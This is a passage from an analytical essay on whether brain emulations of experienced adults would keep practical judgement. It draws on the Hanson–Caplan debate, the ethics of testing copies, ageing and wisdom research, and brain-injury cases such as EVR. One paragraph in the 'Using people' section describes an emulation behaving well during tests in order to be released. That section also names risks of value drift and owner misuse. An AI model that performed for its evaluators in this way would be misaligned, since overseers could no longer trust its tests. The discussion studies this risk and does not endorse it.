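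The two economists also tried to measure how much of the book depended on this dispute. Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan judged them 80 per cent wrong. Hanson reviewed the same verdicts, set aside four that he thought did not count, and found 12 disagreements among the remaining 19 claims, or 63 per cent. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that emulations would be literally robot-like, and without those the figure fell to 31 per cent. Both counts are based on opinions about predictions, so they can't settle who is right about emulations, but they show how much of the disagreement depends on the choice of template.

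Caplan answered in a further post on Econlib that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, which enslaved emulations would not be. His example is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose leading scientists worked in fear of execution and produced a bomb quickly. But this supports fear as a motive better than it supports docility as a trait, because he does not claim that Stalin picked those scientists for being meek. Stalin could also find out whether they had succeeded by testing the bomb. A court has no such simple test of advice about people, and a frightened adviser has good reason to say what his master wants to hear.

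Hanson therefore has the better argument for jobs that need practical understanding, while Caplan's prediction is more plausible for work that is easy to measure. Their views are closer than the exchange suggests. Hanson's 1994 essay expected investors to look for people with pliable values, and his later forecast relies on a tiny elite. Either way, the copies would be unrepresentative of humanity. That would be a minor problem for a court that needs one good clerk, but a more serious one for anyone who hopes that a large population of copies would understand ordinary people because it came from them.

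### Drift under editing and selection

A copy might start with the clerk's judgement and lose it as its owners tried to improve it. Hanson (2016) thinks improvement would be difficult. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a message to a mailing list, he compares the brain to old, tangled financial software. Even with dozens of such programs, extracting a general financial system would be very hard if they were available only as machine code, without the source code. He thinks extracting a generic mind from human brains would be similarly hard. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor reports that he still allows for moderate changes, which might at most double an emulation's IQ before further changes brought little benefit.

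Hanson's comparison is a good reason to expect little deliberate redesign, but owners could change a mind without understanding it. They could make small random alterations to a thousand copies, keep the few that scored best on some test, and repeat. Farmers bred better cows in roughly this way without knowing any genetics. Such selection preserves whatever the test measures and leaves everything else to chance. If the court scored its copies by cases closed per hour, the clerk's patience with confused litigants might disappear within a few rounds, because more patient copies would close fewer cases.

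Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of organisations that study existential risk, raised a similar worry at a 2019 workshop. He suggested that some emulations might be highly capable but not quite human (Wiley, 2019, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*). If emulations could gain an advantage by giving up part of their humanity, competition would favour the ones that did so.

A calculation of Caplan's shows how small risks add up. He was discussing whether emulations would seize human property, but the same arithmetic applies to drift. If something has a chance p of happening in each generation, its chance of happening at least once in n generations is:

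1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Caplan took p to be 0.5 per cent. Because emulations would live through millennia in one human year, he arrived at a chance of about 40 per cent per year, which corresponds to roughly a hundred generations. Suppose that each round of editing also has a 0.5 per cent chance of spoiling some skill that no test covers. After a hundred rounds, the chance that at least one has done damage is again about 40 per cent. The 0.5 per cent for editing is only illustrative, and the formula assumes that the rounds are independent and leaves out any repairs.

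Supporters of copying can reply that people's values and judgement change over the decades anyway, and that most people approve of the result. The clerk may be glad to be less hot-tempered than he was at thirty. But he judges the change by the values he has now, and an edited copy would do the same, so its approval would be weak evidence that the editing had gone well.

As a better safeguard, the court could keep the original scan and occasionally run it on the same cases as the edited copy, or ask the living clerk what he would have done. This would catch many losses, as long as someone thought to include the right cases and was willing to slow down to review the results. The objection is therefore strongest against copies that competing owners edit many times, and much weaker against a copy that goes on working without such edits, since ordinary experience changes it much as it would have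 changed the clerk.

### Using people

Practical understanding also helps people who mean harm. The clerk knows that many tenants give up when the court sends them a third form. He can use this to warn a tenant that the third form is the last one, or to tell a landlord how to wear the tenant out. A copy that kept all of his understanding could do either.

Randal Koene, the founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, opened the foundation's 2019 workshop with an extreme version of this worry. Wiley reports that he asked whether a single bad actor, once emulated, might come to dominate everyone else. Bradley and Saad's story describes a less exotic danger, in which a fictional company prepares special editions of Emma for armies and totalitarian regimes.

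Caplan thinks that emulations chosen for docility would not seriously threaten humanity. But a docile copy does what its owner wants, so its safety depends on the owner's character. Copying many different people might be safer, because the decent ones could band together against the others, as people do now. That works only while no copy or owner becomes much more powerful than the rest. Power can also change how people treat those below them.

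A copy's understanding of people would also make its motives harder to check. Bradley and Saad point out that a prisoner who shares none of the prison's aims may still behave well to get released. An emulation could do the same during testing. The clerk has spent thirty years watching witnesses try to make a good impression, so his copy would have a fair idea of what its examiners wanted to see. Its good behaviour in an obvious test would therefore be weaker evidence of good motives than the same behaviour from a copy that understood people badly.

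### The ethics of testing, editing and discarding copies

Engineers would usually deal with these problems by testing copies, editing the ones that fail, and discarding those they can't fix. Many of the tests would have to be secret to be informative. Bradley and Saad argue that this process would probably wrong the copies, and use Emma's story to show how.

Emma's makers build her from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. They trick her into thinking she has escaped, and watch whether she tries to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals stay the same, and they routinely delete whole copies of her. By the time she is useful, she has the mental abilities of a normal adult, and the scientific evidence of her day strongly suggests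 she is conscious.

Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in this treatment. The secret tests involve deception and surveillance, and some of them cause suffering. Editing her beliefs and goals amounts to brainwashing, and limiting her abilities stunts her because it isn't done for her benefit. Deleting a copy destroys a person. Bradley and Saad also object to creating her for such a purpose, confining her, making her work without pay and denying her any political voice.

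One defence they consider is that the company might give Emma enough pleasure to outweigh the harm. They reply that a person who punches a colleague in the nose still wrongs her, even if he once helped her get a pay rise. They add that pleasure given to a later copy can't make up for what happened to one that no longer exists. They also doubt that companies would pay to provide the pleasure, since many shoppers already prefer cheaper meat to meat from animals that had a better life.

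Keeping backups instead of deleting copies would reduce the destruction. But the company would then have created more individuals, and it would need a rule for when to make a backup and a way to ensure that nobody deleted it later. The company might also say that if it slows down, a less scrupulous rival will get there first. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons like this, the companies help to create the race they use as an excuse.

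Consent seems easier to obtain from the clerk than from Emma. Emma begins as a confused blend of thousands of brains, so nobody can ask her permission before the process that shapes her starts. The clerk, a competent adult, could read a description of the tests before his scan and agree to them, even to being deceived at times he would not know about. His copy would also avoid the millions of subjective years that Emma spends becoming coherent.

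If he agreed, the copy would remember consenting, but it might want to withdraw that consent after the first staged bereavement. If the court then erased the copy's memory of that test, the copy would consent again, and the court could repeat the cycle indefinitely. Bradley and Saad note that consent at one point in such a process doesn't guarantee consent at another, because the mind may have changed drastically. They also think consent needs stronger evidence when the treatment is harmful and mainly benefits someone else, as with donating a kidney to a stranger.

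Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the probability that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50 per cent or more. A builder might deny that a copy can be wronged, but in their view even a 1 per cent chance that her interests matter about as much as a human's would require a justification, given how many copies there are and how long they live in subjective time. Nobody would let an airline or a drinks company impose a risk that high on its customers. Bradley and Saad argue for a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds until someone has met these challenges, though they do not claim that ethical testing is impossible.

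To sell the copy as a clerk, the builder has to argue that it is enough like the man it was modelled on to understand a frightened tenant as that man would. The stronger the evidence for this, the harder it is to claim that the copy is too unlike him to mind being deceived or deleted.

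## What psychology finds about adults' understanding of people and institutions

A copy starts out knowing no more than its template did when it was scanned. Before copying a 55-year-old head teacher, an education authority would want to know what she has learned about people and institutions that a capable 25-year-old teacher has not. Psychologists have tested how well adults of different ages read faces and reason about quarrels, and have compared experienced professionals' forecasts with what later happened. The results vary considerably by ability.

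Most of the studies of age compare people of different ages at one point in time. A 70-year-old and a 25-year-old also differ in their schooling and the customs they grew up with, so a gap between them may not come from growing older.

### Reading feelings and thoughts

In *When does cognitive functioning peak?* (2015), the psychologists Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine looked for the ages at which people do best on different mental tests. They combined results from 48,537 online participants with the published norms of standard IQ and memory tests. Pacific Standard's *At What Age Does Your Brain Peak?* describes one part of the work, in which 21,926 website visitors aged 10 to 71 took four tests. These covered vocabulary, turning strings of numbers into symbols, remembering objects seen a moment before, and judging what a person was feeling from their eyes alone.

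No single age was best for every ability. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, speed of processing peaked in the late teens, memory for names in the early twenties, and the ability to recall faces at about 30. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Skills Peak at Different Ages Across Adulthood* reports that vocabulary peaked in the late sixties or early seventies. Scores on the eyes test peaked in people's forties and fifties, and an employer might want to copy someone of about that age.

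The exact ages are less certain than the general pattern. *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, which analyses a recent edition of a widely used adult intelligence test, puts the peak of verbal comprehension at 45 to 54. *Cognition across the Lifespan*, with a sample of 45,779 people, puts the verbal peak at about 23 for women and 39 for men. The tests measure slightly different things, and the samples differ. Older people who take tests on a website for fun may be unusually sharp for their age, which would make the peaks appear later.

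Other researchers have found that older adults are worse at theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want or feel. *A meta-analytic review of age differences in theory of mind* (Henry, Phillips and colleagues, 2013) pooled 23 datasets covering 790 younger and 672 older adults. The tests included short stories, videos, photographs of eyes, and accounts of social blunders. Older adults did worse on every type, with a correlation of −0.41 between age group and score. With few exceptions, the gap was wider than on matched tasks that did not require thinking about minds, so general slowness does not seem to explain all of it.

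An updated review, *Meta-analysis on age-related differences in mentalizing*, covers 72 studies and reaches a similar result. Younger adults scored an average of 0.75 standard deviations higher than older adults. If scores follow a bell curve, the average younger adult would do better than about 77 per cent of the older ones.

These reviews conflict with Hartshorne and Germine less than they seem to. They compare younger adults with older ones, and an ability that peaks at 50 could still fall below its youthful level by 75. The reviews are a reason not to model an AI on a very old person's mind, but they provide little evidence about a head teacher of 55.

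It is also unclear what older people have lost. Cho and Cohen (2019), in *Explaining age-related decline in theory of mind*, gave people tasks that put less strain on executive function, the mental control used to hold several things in mind and suppress a wrong answer. On these tasks, older adults kept track of other people's beliefs as well as younger ones did. They conclude that the underlying ability survives while the control needed to use it weakens. A faithful copy of an old person would have both the sound understanding and the weak control.

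Most of the tests are also unlike ordinary life. The head teacher rarely has to judge a stranger from a photograph of his eyes. She knows the boy outside her office, has heard about his parents' separation, and can ask him what is wrong. Stewart (2019) found no general age-related difficulty on a task designed to reflect real situations. But older participants in *The Aging of the Social Mind* answered questions about video clips of people much less accurately than younger ones, even though video is more lifelike than photographs. The updated meta-analysis found no sign that realism made a difference, but so few of its studies used realistic tasks that it could easily have missed an effect.

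### Reasoning about other people's quarrels

Dealing with two angry colleagues takes more than recognising that they are angry. It also takes reasoning about their conflict, which Igor Grossmann, Richard Nisbett and others tested in *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age* (2010). Earlier work by the psychologist Paul Baltes had found that wisdom increases little after young adulthood, but his participants were mostly well educated, and he gave them problems a sentence or two long. Grossmann's team drew a random sample from a Michigan county and gave people much more material to consider.

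They interviewed 247 people in three age groups: 25 to 40, 41 to 59, and 60 and over. Each person read invented newspaper articles about disputes in countries they didn't know well. In one, Kyrgyz immigrants to Tajikistan wanted to keep their customs and the Tajiks wanted them to assimilate. The interviewer asked what would happen next and why. Raters who did not know the speakers' ages then scored the transcripts on six habits of thought:

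- considering the views of both sides
- expecting circumstances to change
- seeing several ways the dispute might go
- admitting the limits of one's own knowledge
- looking for a compromise
- looking for a way to resolve the conflict

People over 60 scored highest in the first study by Grossmann's team. In the second, participants read letters to an advice columnist about trouble between spouses, friends and siblings, and the oldest group again did best on nearly every measure (HealthDay, 2010). The team suggested giving older people key roles in legal decisions, counselling and negotiations between groups.

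This is the best evidence that mature adults have something to teach about people, but it is evidence about a style of reasoning. The disputes were invented, so nobody could check whether the older participants correctly predicted how they would turn out. Professional counsellors and wisdom researchers agreed that the six habits were wise, which makes the scoring less arbitrary but doesn't show that a person who scores well can settle a real argument between two teachers.

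The increase in wise reasoning with age also seems to depend on where people live. Grossmann, Karasawa and Izumi (2012), in *Aging and Wisdom*, compared 225 Americans with 186 people in Tokyo, all aged 25 to 75. Among the Americans, the correlation between age and wise reasoning was 0.53 for disputes between groups and 0.24 for disputes between individuals. In Tokyo, both correlations were close to zero (−0.01 and −0.06). The American participants appear to be largely those of the 2010 study, so their scores aren't an independent replication.

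Young and middle-aged Japanese participants reasoned more wisely than Americans of the same age. Among older participants, Americans reasoned more wisely than Japanese about disputes between groups, but not about personal ones. Grossmann and colleagues suggest that Japanese people learn early how to prevent conflict, while Americans get into more of it and keep learning from it. They did not test this explanation, and a difference between generations of Americans could produce the same pattern. If they are right, wise reasoning depends on the practice someone has had, and age is only a rough guide to that.

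Two findings from the same data matter for choosing a template. In the American sample, people's willingness to admit the limits of their knowledge hardly increased with age (the correlations were 0.12 and 0.04), and knowing when to ask for help depends on that habit. Scores on one story also predicted scores on another very weakly (average correlations were between 0.15 and 0.18). A candidate who reasoned well about a land dispute might therefore be ordinary on the next problem, so an employer would need to see her handle many cases before concluding that she was wise.

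### Reasoning about one's own quarrels

People tend to reason less wisely about their own problems than about other people's. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, named this tendency after the biblical king, who gave others excellent advice but managed his own life badly. In their first experiment, 104 students in romantic relationships imagined either that their own partner had been unfaithful or that a close friend's partner had. Those thinking about the friend were more ready to look for compromise, consider other viewpoints, and admit what they didn't know. The two groups differed by about one standard deviation.

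A second experiment, with 120 students, tested a remedy. Students who thought about their own trouble using their own name and "he" or "she" instead of "I" reasoned about as wisely as people thinking about a friend. In the third experiment, Grossmann and Kross found that adults aged 60 to 80 reasoned no more wisely about personal conflicts than adults aged 20 to 40, and that the remedy worked equally well for both groups.

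Grossmann and Kross had anticipated that age might not help people understand quarrels they know well. Long experience teaches people how quarrels usually go, but someone who knows the details of a particular quarrel tends to rely on those and forget the usual pattern. This would explain why older people did better with strangers in Tajikistan than with people close to them. Rakoczy et al. (2017) describe perspective-taking as stable through most of adulthood on tasks that favour no age group, and attribute the improvements Grossmann found to the kind of task.

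Later research has also found a gap between advising others and managing oneself, though it is probably smaller than the first experiment suggested. *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, a meta-analysis of six studies, estimates the gap at 0.317 standard deviations. There were too few studies to check whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

This is another reason to use a copy mainly as an adviser. The head teacher's copy would probably do better at helping a colleague with a difficult parent than at arguing about its own working conditions. A 20-year-old can also learn the remedy in a few minutes, which weakens the case for copying a mature person, at least for this skill.

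### Whether power makes people worse at it

People who know institutions from the inside have often held power in them. If power makes people worse at seeing other points of view, the most experienced people an AI could be modelled on would have that weakness. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that power does have this effect. They asked some students to recall a time when they had power over somebody, and others a time when somebody had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their forehead. Of those who had recalled having power, 33 per cent drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others. In a further experiment, students who had recalled having power made more mistakes in reading emotions from faces.

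The result became well known but has not held up well. In 2016, Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated one of Galinsky's experiments as part of a large project with students at 20 universities, and found no clear effect. Even if the original result were sound, the effect of remembering power for a few minutes would be weak evidence of how running a school for fifteen years affects someone. A head teacher can get used to people laughing at her jokes, but she also hears more complaints than anyone else at the school.

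There is better evidence about social class, which is related to power but distinct from it. Brienza and Grossmann (2017), in *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, surveyed 2,145 people online and interviewed 299 working-class and middle-class adults. People of higher class reasoned less wisely about conflicts with others, and differences in cognitive ability did not explain the gap. Hanson forecasts that a tiny elite will supply most of the templates, and this finding suggests that such an elite may be a less promising source than it seems. However, the finding is only an association, and some people of high standing reason very well.

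### Self-management

The evidence on self-management is stronger in one respect, because researchers have followed the same people for years, so differences between generations can't explain the changes they found. In 2006, Brent Roberts and colleagues combined 92 samples from such studies and found that people on average become more conscientious (more organised, reliable and persistent) and more emotionally stable (less prone to anxiety and anger). Much of the change came between the ages of 20 and 40.

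An employer would therefore have some reason to prefer an AI modelled on a forty-year-old mind to one modelled on a twenty-year-old mind, but less reason to insist on a sixty-year-old one. PsyPost's *When do humans reach their psychological peak?* describes an attempt to find the best overall age by combining test scores and personality traits in one index. With 55 per cent of the weight on intelligence and 45 per cent on personality, the index peaked near age 60 and then fell, until 85-year-olds scored far below 18-year-olds. But researchers chose those weights, and a job that needs quick reactions would call for different ones. The index also lets a gain in patience offset a loss of memory, although greater patience does not make up for worse memory in an office.

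Personality questionnaires mostly record what people are like in the lives they lead. A head teacher may be punctual partly because a bell rings and children are waiting, and she may keep her temper because a deputy takes over when she is tired. A copy of her brain would have the habits she formed under these conditions, but not the bell or the deputy. The studies cannot separate the effects of habits from those of circumstances, because nobody in them lost their whole way of life at once.

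Some abilities that self-management depends on also weaken while character improves. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* pools data on 14,389 adults tracked over time. Average scores for attention, executive function and several other abilities began to fall in the early thirties, and average memory scores began to fall after 50, though individuals varied greatly. In Grossmann's interviews in Michigan and Tokyo, older people also strayed from the subject more. An experienced adult might therefore be better at deciding to finish a report by Friday but slightly worse at concentrating on it during a noisy afternoon.

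### When to trust an experienced person's intuition

The findings so far use age as a proxy for experience, but people of the same age have had very different experiences. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, explains when experience produces real skill. Klein had studied fire commanders and admired their intuition, while Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong. They found that they mostly agreed.

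They adopt the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. Something in a situation reminds the expert of a pattern in memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. It follows that a person can trust an intuition only under two conditions:

1. The surroundings are regular enough to provide valid cues. A burning building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse, whereas public information gives almost no sign of which share price will rise.
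2. The person has had enough opportunity to learn the cues. That takes practice, and feedback that is clear and prompt enough to correct mistakes.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers worked out what the nurses had noticed by asking them about individual cases. Some of the signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

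The nurses are a good example of the first premise, since they had valuable knowledge from experience that wasn't in books. But the researchers then turned the signs they had identified into a training course, which hospitals used widely. This is less helpful to supporters of copying, because it shows that a patient interviewer can bring out some of what skilled people can't put into words unprompted. Where that works, a course could teach the knowledge for less than it would cost to copy a brain.

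When either condition fails, people still have intuitions and still feel sure of them. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he had come to know each one. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as confident about each new candidate. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, did not wash his hands, and gave them the disease. A copy of him would have inherited his confidence, which rested on thirty years of predictions that he had made come true himself.

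Kahneman's failure as an interviewer shows that there is more than one kind of knowledge about people. The head teacher should trust her sense that a boy is about to cry much more than her sense that an applicant will still be a good teacher in five years. She learns within a minute whether she was right about the boy, and she has had this experience thousands of times. With applicants, she learns years later how the ones she hired turned out, which depends on much besides the applicant, and she never learns how those she turned down would have done.

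In a review that Kahneman and Klein discuss, James Shanteau similarly found real expertise among test pilots, accountants, livestock judges and insurance analysts, but poor performance among court judges, personnel selectors, clinical psychologists and college admissions officers, who all judge people for a living. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were expert at some parts of their jobs and not at others. Kahneman and Klein think this is normal for professionals. An auditor, for example, may be excellent with unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

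Inconsistency also makes people's judgments less accurate. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test results whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then built a simple statistical model of each clinician, which gave each of 11 test scores the weight that the clinician seemed to give it. On new cases, the models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied each clinician's rule the same way every time, while the clinician's use of it varied from day to day.

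Goldberg's result suggests that a more faithful copy of a mind is not always a better one. A perfect emulation of a clinician would also reproduce the errors the clinician makes on bad days. For a narrow, repeated judgement of this kind, a crude model that keeps only the main pattern may give better advice. The head teacher's work is seldom so narrow, and no one could work out from eleven numbers how to speak to a bereaved child.

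### Why judgement about whole institutions is often poor

People learn much of what they know about their own institution under Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The head teacher knows that the local authority rejects any request for money that arrives after the end of March, because it has rejected several of hers. She also knows which governor must hear about a plan before the meeting. The rules stay the same for years, and she quickly finds out when she has made a mistake. The builder in the planning example needed this kind of knowledge, and there is no reason to doubt that experienced people have a great deal of it.

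She is much less able to judge whether a national reform of school inspection will raise standards. She may see two or three such reforms in her career. Each one comes with new money, a new minister or a change in exam rules, so she can't tell what caused the results. Her long experience will make her answer sound convincing without making it much more likely to be right.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested judgements on this scale over many years. He asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to estimate the chances of future events, then checked what happened. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that such forecasting is impossible because large historical developments are too complex. As an example, they note that Hitler, Stalin and Mao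 each began as a fertilised egg that might have been female.

That conclusion fits long-range forecasts better than short-range ones. In later tournaments run by Tetlock and others, some people were consistently better than the rest at forecasting questions that resolved within about a year. Unlike experts on television, they received scores on their forecasts. This prompt feedback may have helped them, as the second condition would suggest, although the organisers also found people with a talent for forecasting.

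In 2018, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published a test of how well people predict others' behaviour. Online workers pressed keys for various rewards or after various kinds of encouragement, and 208 academic experts predicted the workers' effort under 15 of these arrangements. The experts did fairly well as a group, and their average forecast was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. But senior and much-cited academics did no better than junior ones. Students and other non-experts made larger errors but were about as good at ranking the arrangements by effort.

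A larger trial gave a less encouraging result. In 2021, Katy Milkman and colleagues reported on a trial of 54 programmes designed to get about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. Gym staff know a lot about why people stop coming, but without a controlled trial they seldom learn what the same members would have done under a different programme.

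For questions like these, one person is a poor template, however distinguished. DellaVigna and Pope's results suggest that an authority planning a reform would do better to average many people's guesses, and better still to try the reform in some schools first. The head teacher would be more useful once the trial began, because she could predict which teachers would quietly ignore the new forms and which parents would complain. She would know by half-term whether she was right.

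## What brain injury shows about losing practical judgement

The first premise is that practical understanding is stored in the brain. Few people doubt this in general, since a bad enough brain injury can destroy any skill. Anyone who plans to copy a brain also needs to know whether a small fault could ruin a person's judgement while the rest of the mind worked normally. Neurologists have described patients who were roughly like this. Most of them had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area on the underside and inner surfaces of the frontal lobes, just above the eyes. As Schneider and Koenigs (2017) recount, Blumer and Benson called the condition "pseudopsychopathy" in 1975. Their patients behaved rather like psychopaths but showed little or no intellectual impairment on standard tests.

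### Patient EVR

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published the best-known modern case in 1985. Their patient, EVR, managed the accounts at a home-building firm. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes him as a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. At 35 he had a tumour that pressed on both frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed it, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged.

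EVR's test scores after the operation were excellent. His IQ was in the superior range, and he was average or better on every part of the intelligence test. When examiners gave him items to remember and then made him do sums for fifteen seconds, he recalled 95 per cent of the items. He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to notice when the examiner changes the rule. Many people with frontal damage keep using the old rule, but EVR completed all six rounds in seventy cards.

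Even so, he needed prompting to get ready in the morning. He understood a client's documents well, but he might break off from sorting them to spend the whole day reading one, or spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date or by size. His employer dismissed him, and so did later ones. He then put all his savings into a partnership with a man his old firm had fired. Family and friends warned him against it, the business failed, and he went bankrupt, according to the 1985 report quoted by Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023) in *Economic and social values in the brain*. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* adds that he went through two divorces in two years and could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant. He would compare menus and seating plans, drive to each place to see how busy it was, and still not decide.

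For a time he could not get disability benefits either, because several professionals had relied on the tests and declared his mental faculties intact.

EVR had trouble with two of the three abilities that an AI modelled on an adult is supposed to inherit. He misjudged a business partner and could not manage his own day, but his knowledge of the business world seems to have survived.

### Knowing the answer and acting on it

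EVR might have forgotten how people behave. To find out, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him five tests of social knowledge, which they published in 1991:

- He suggested ways to stop a spouse getting angry about a broken flowerpot, and thought of as many relevant ones as healthy people did.
- He described what might happen after a bank teller handed someone too much money. He mentioned consequences more often than healthy people did.
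- He explained how characters in ten stories could have reached a social goal, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood, and did so faultlessly.
- He looked at thirty cartoons of people together and picked what would probably happen next about as well as healthy people.
- He discussed whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. His reasoning fell between the fourth and fifth stages of a five-stage scale, and only about 11 per cent of middle-class American men reach the fifth by the age of 36.

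At the end of one session, after listing plenty of workable options, he smiled and said he still wouldn't know what to do.

Most of the tests asked only for possibilities, so he didn't have to choose one. He also didn't have to deal with anyone's reaction, whereas a real spouse would reply to the first apology, and the reply might call for a different second one. The examiner told him that there was a problem, but a real bank customer would have to notice the extra money himself. A person can therefore answer questions about social situations very well and still be unable to handle them in real life.

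EVR's results also complicate the premise that practical understanding is stored in the brain. The surgery removed something he needed to act well, but not his knowledge of people. That knowledge must have been stored elsewhere in his brain, and he could still retrieve it when asked. Damasio (1996) makes the same point about such patients in general in *Somatic marker hypothesis*. A copy would therefore need both the stored knowledge and the circuits that put it to use.

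Other patients have also lost some of their ability to read people. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared 20 patients with this damage, 9 patients with damage higher up and further out in the frontal lobes, and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the patients with ventromedial damage were worse than the volunteers at interpreting unspoken signs of emotion. Saver and Damasio had presented most of their test problems in words, which may have made the patients' social abilities look more complete than they were.

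The age at injury seems to matter too. EVR had followed ordinary social rules for most of his life before he stopped. Greene and Haidt (2002) observe that patients like him mostly harm themselves, and contrast them with two people injured in early childhood, who behaved more like psychopaths. As adults, those two also did badly on the kind of moral reasoning test that EVR passed. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a person may need these circuits to learn how to treat people, even if an adult who has already learned it can keep that knowledge after losing them.

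### The Iowa gambling task

For years neurologists had no laboratory test that could detect EVR's problem. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, devised a card game for the purpose, now known as the Iowa gambling task. It works like this:

1. The examiner lends the player $2,000 in play money and asks him to make as much profit as he can.
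2. The player turns over one card at a time from any of four decks, and may switch decks whenever he likes.
3. Every card pays him something. Some cards also carry a penalty, which he discovers only after turning them over.
4. The examiner stops the game after 100 cards, without having told the player how long it would last.

Two of the decks pay more per card but lose money over time. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the payoffs card by card, and the first ten cards of each deck work out as follows:

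| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | +$250 |

Bechara and colleagues asked people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud as they played, and even they could not work out the net result of each deck. Players have to form an impression of which decks are risky, much as people do with business partners.

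The 44 healthy players tried all four decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. EVR and six similar patients began the same way but kept going back to A and B. After a heavy loss they avoided the deck for a few turns, as anyone would, and then returned to it. Nine patients with damage in other parts of the brain did as well as healthy people, although several had poor memories. Healthy people improved when they repeated the game, but EVR played again a month later, the day after that, and six months later without ever improving.

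Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were guided by immediate prospects and insensitive to later consequences. However, the researchers had selected the six patients for their history of poor decisions in daily life. The experiment shows that the game can detect such a problem, but not how often damage to this area causes one.

### Whether bodily signals guide decisions

Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that bodily signals help people choose. Suppose an accountant once lost money to a charming partner and felt sick about it. His brain links that kind of situation to that feeling. When another charming man proposes a deal, part of the feeling comes back and marks the deal as bad before the accountant has gone through the figures. Damasio thinks the ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores the link. Without that region, a patient can list the options, but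 none feels better or worse than the others. That would fit EVR's evenings of driving between restaurants.

In 1997, Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues tested this by measuring tiny changes in how much players sweated. Healthy players began to sweat more before reaching for a bad deck, even before they could say which decks were bad. The patients showed no such response. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad, but still chose from them.

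Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the experiment in 2004. Bechara's team had asked players broad questions about what they knew, and players might not mention suspicions they were still unsure of. Maia and McClelland asked healthy players to rate each deck and estimate what it paid. When players chose well, they nearly always knew enough to account for the choice, so it could be explained without an unconscious signal. Maia and McClelland also suggested a simpler explanation for the patients' choices, which was that they might just be bad at unlearning a preference. The bad decks start with a run of gains, so players first learn to like them and then have to unlearn it.

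Bechara's team replied in 2005 that the theory required only that emotional signals help with the choice, whether or not the person is aware of them. It did not require people to choose well without knowing why. On this reading, the most important evidence is the three patients who knew the right answer and did not act on it, which Maia and McClelland's study of healthy players could not explain. The two sides did not reach agreement, and Chiu, Huang and colleagues were still re-examining the figures in 2022, in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*.

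The reply reconciles the theory with the questionnaire results, but the theory still predicts that bodily responses will differ between good and bad decks. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured players' sweating and asked them after every ten cards what they knew. They found no sign at any stage that players sweated differently before choosing from good and bad decks. Most players had partial knowledge from about the twentieth card. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* used a game whose odds changed as people played, and it didn't support the theory either. The evidence that sweating and similar signals steer healthy people's choices is therefore weak. EVR lost his savings whatever the right explanation is, so his case does not depend on this evidence.

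### Later studies of patients

In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested the idea about unlearning by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks produced heavy losses from the start. Patients with ventromedial damage then chose about as well as healthy people. This fits the review by Messimeris and colleagues of group studies published between 1990 and 2023. They found that patients fairly consistently have trouble when a choice that used to be rewarded no longer is. They also report that people with damage elsewhere can do badly on the gambling task, so a poor score doesn't show where the injury is.

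The effects on other laboratory tests are mixed and often small. Some studies found that patients were more impatient for rewards or took more risks, while others found no difference. Patients' preferences vary more from one occasion to the next, but most patients can still make decisions readily. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* reports that people with such damage can choose more rationally. One patient in that study, MJ, had held a fairly demanding job before a brain haemorrhage changed his personality.

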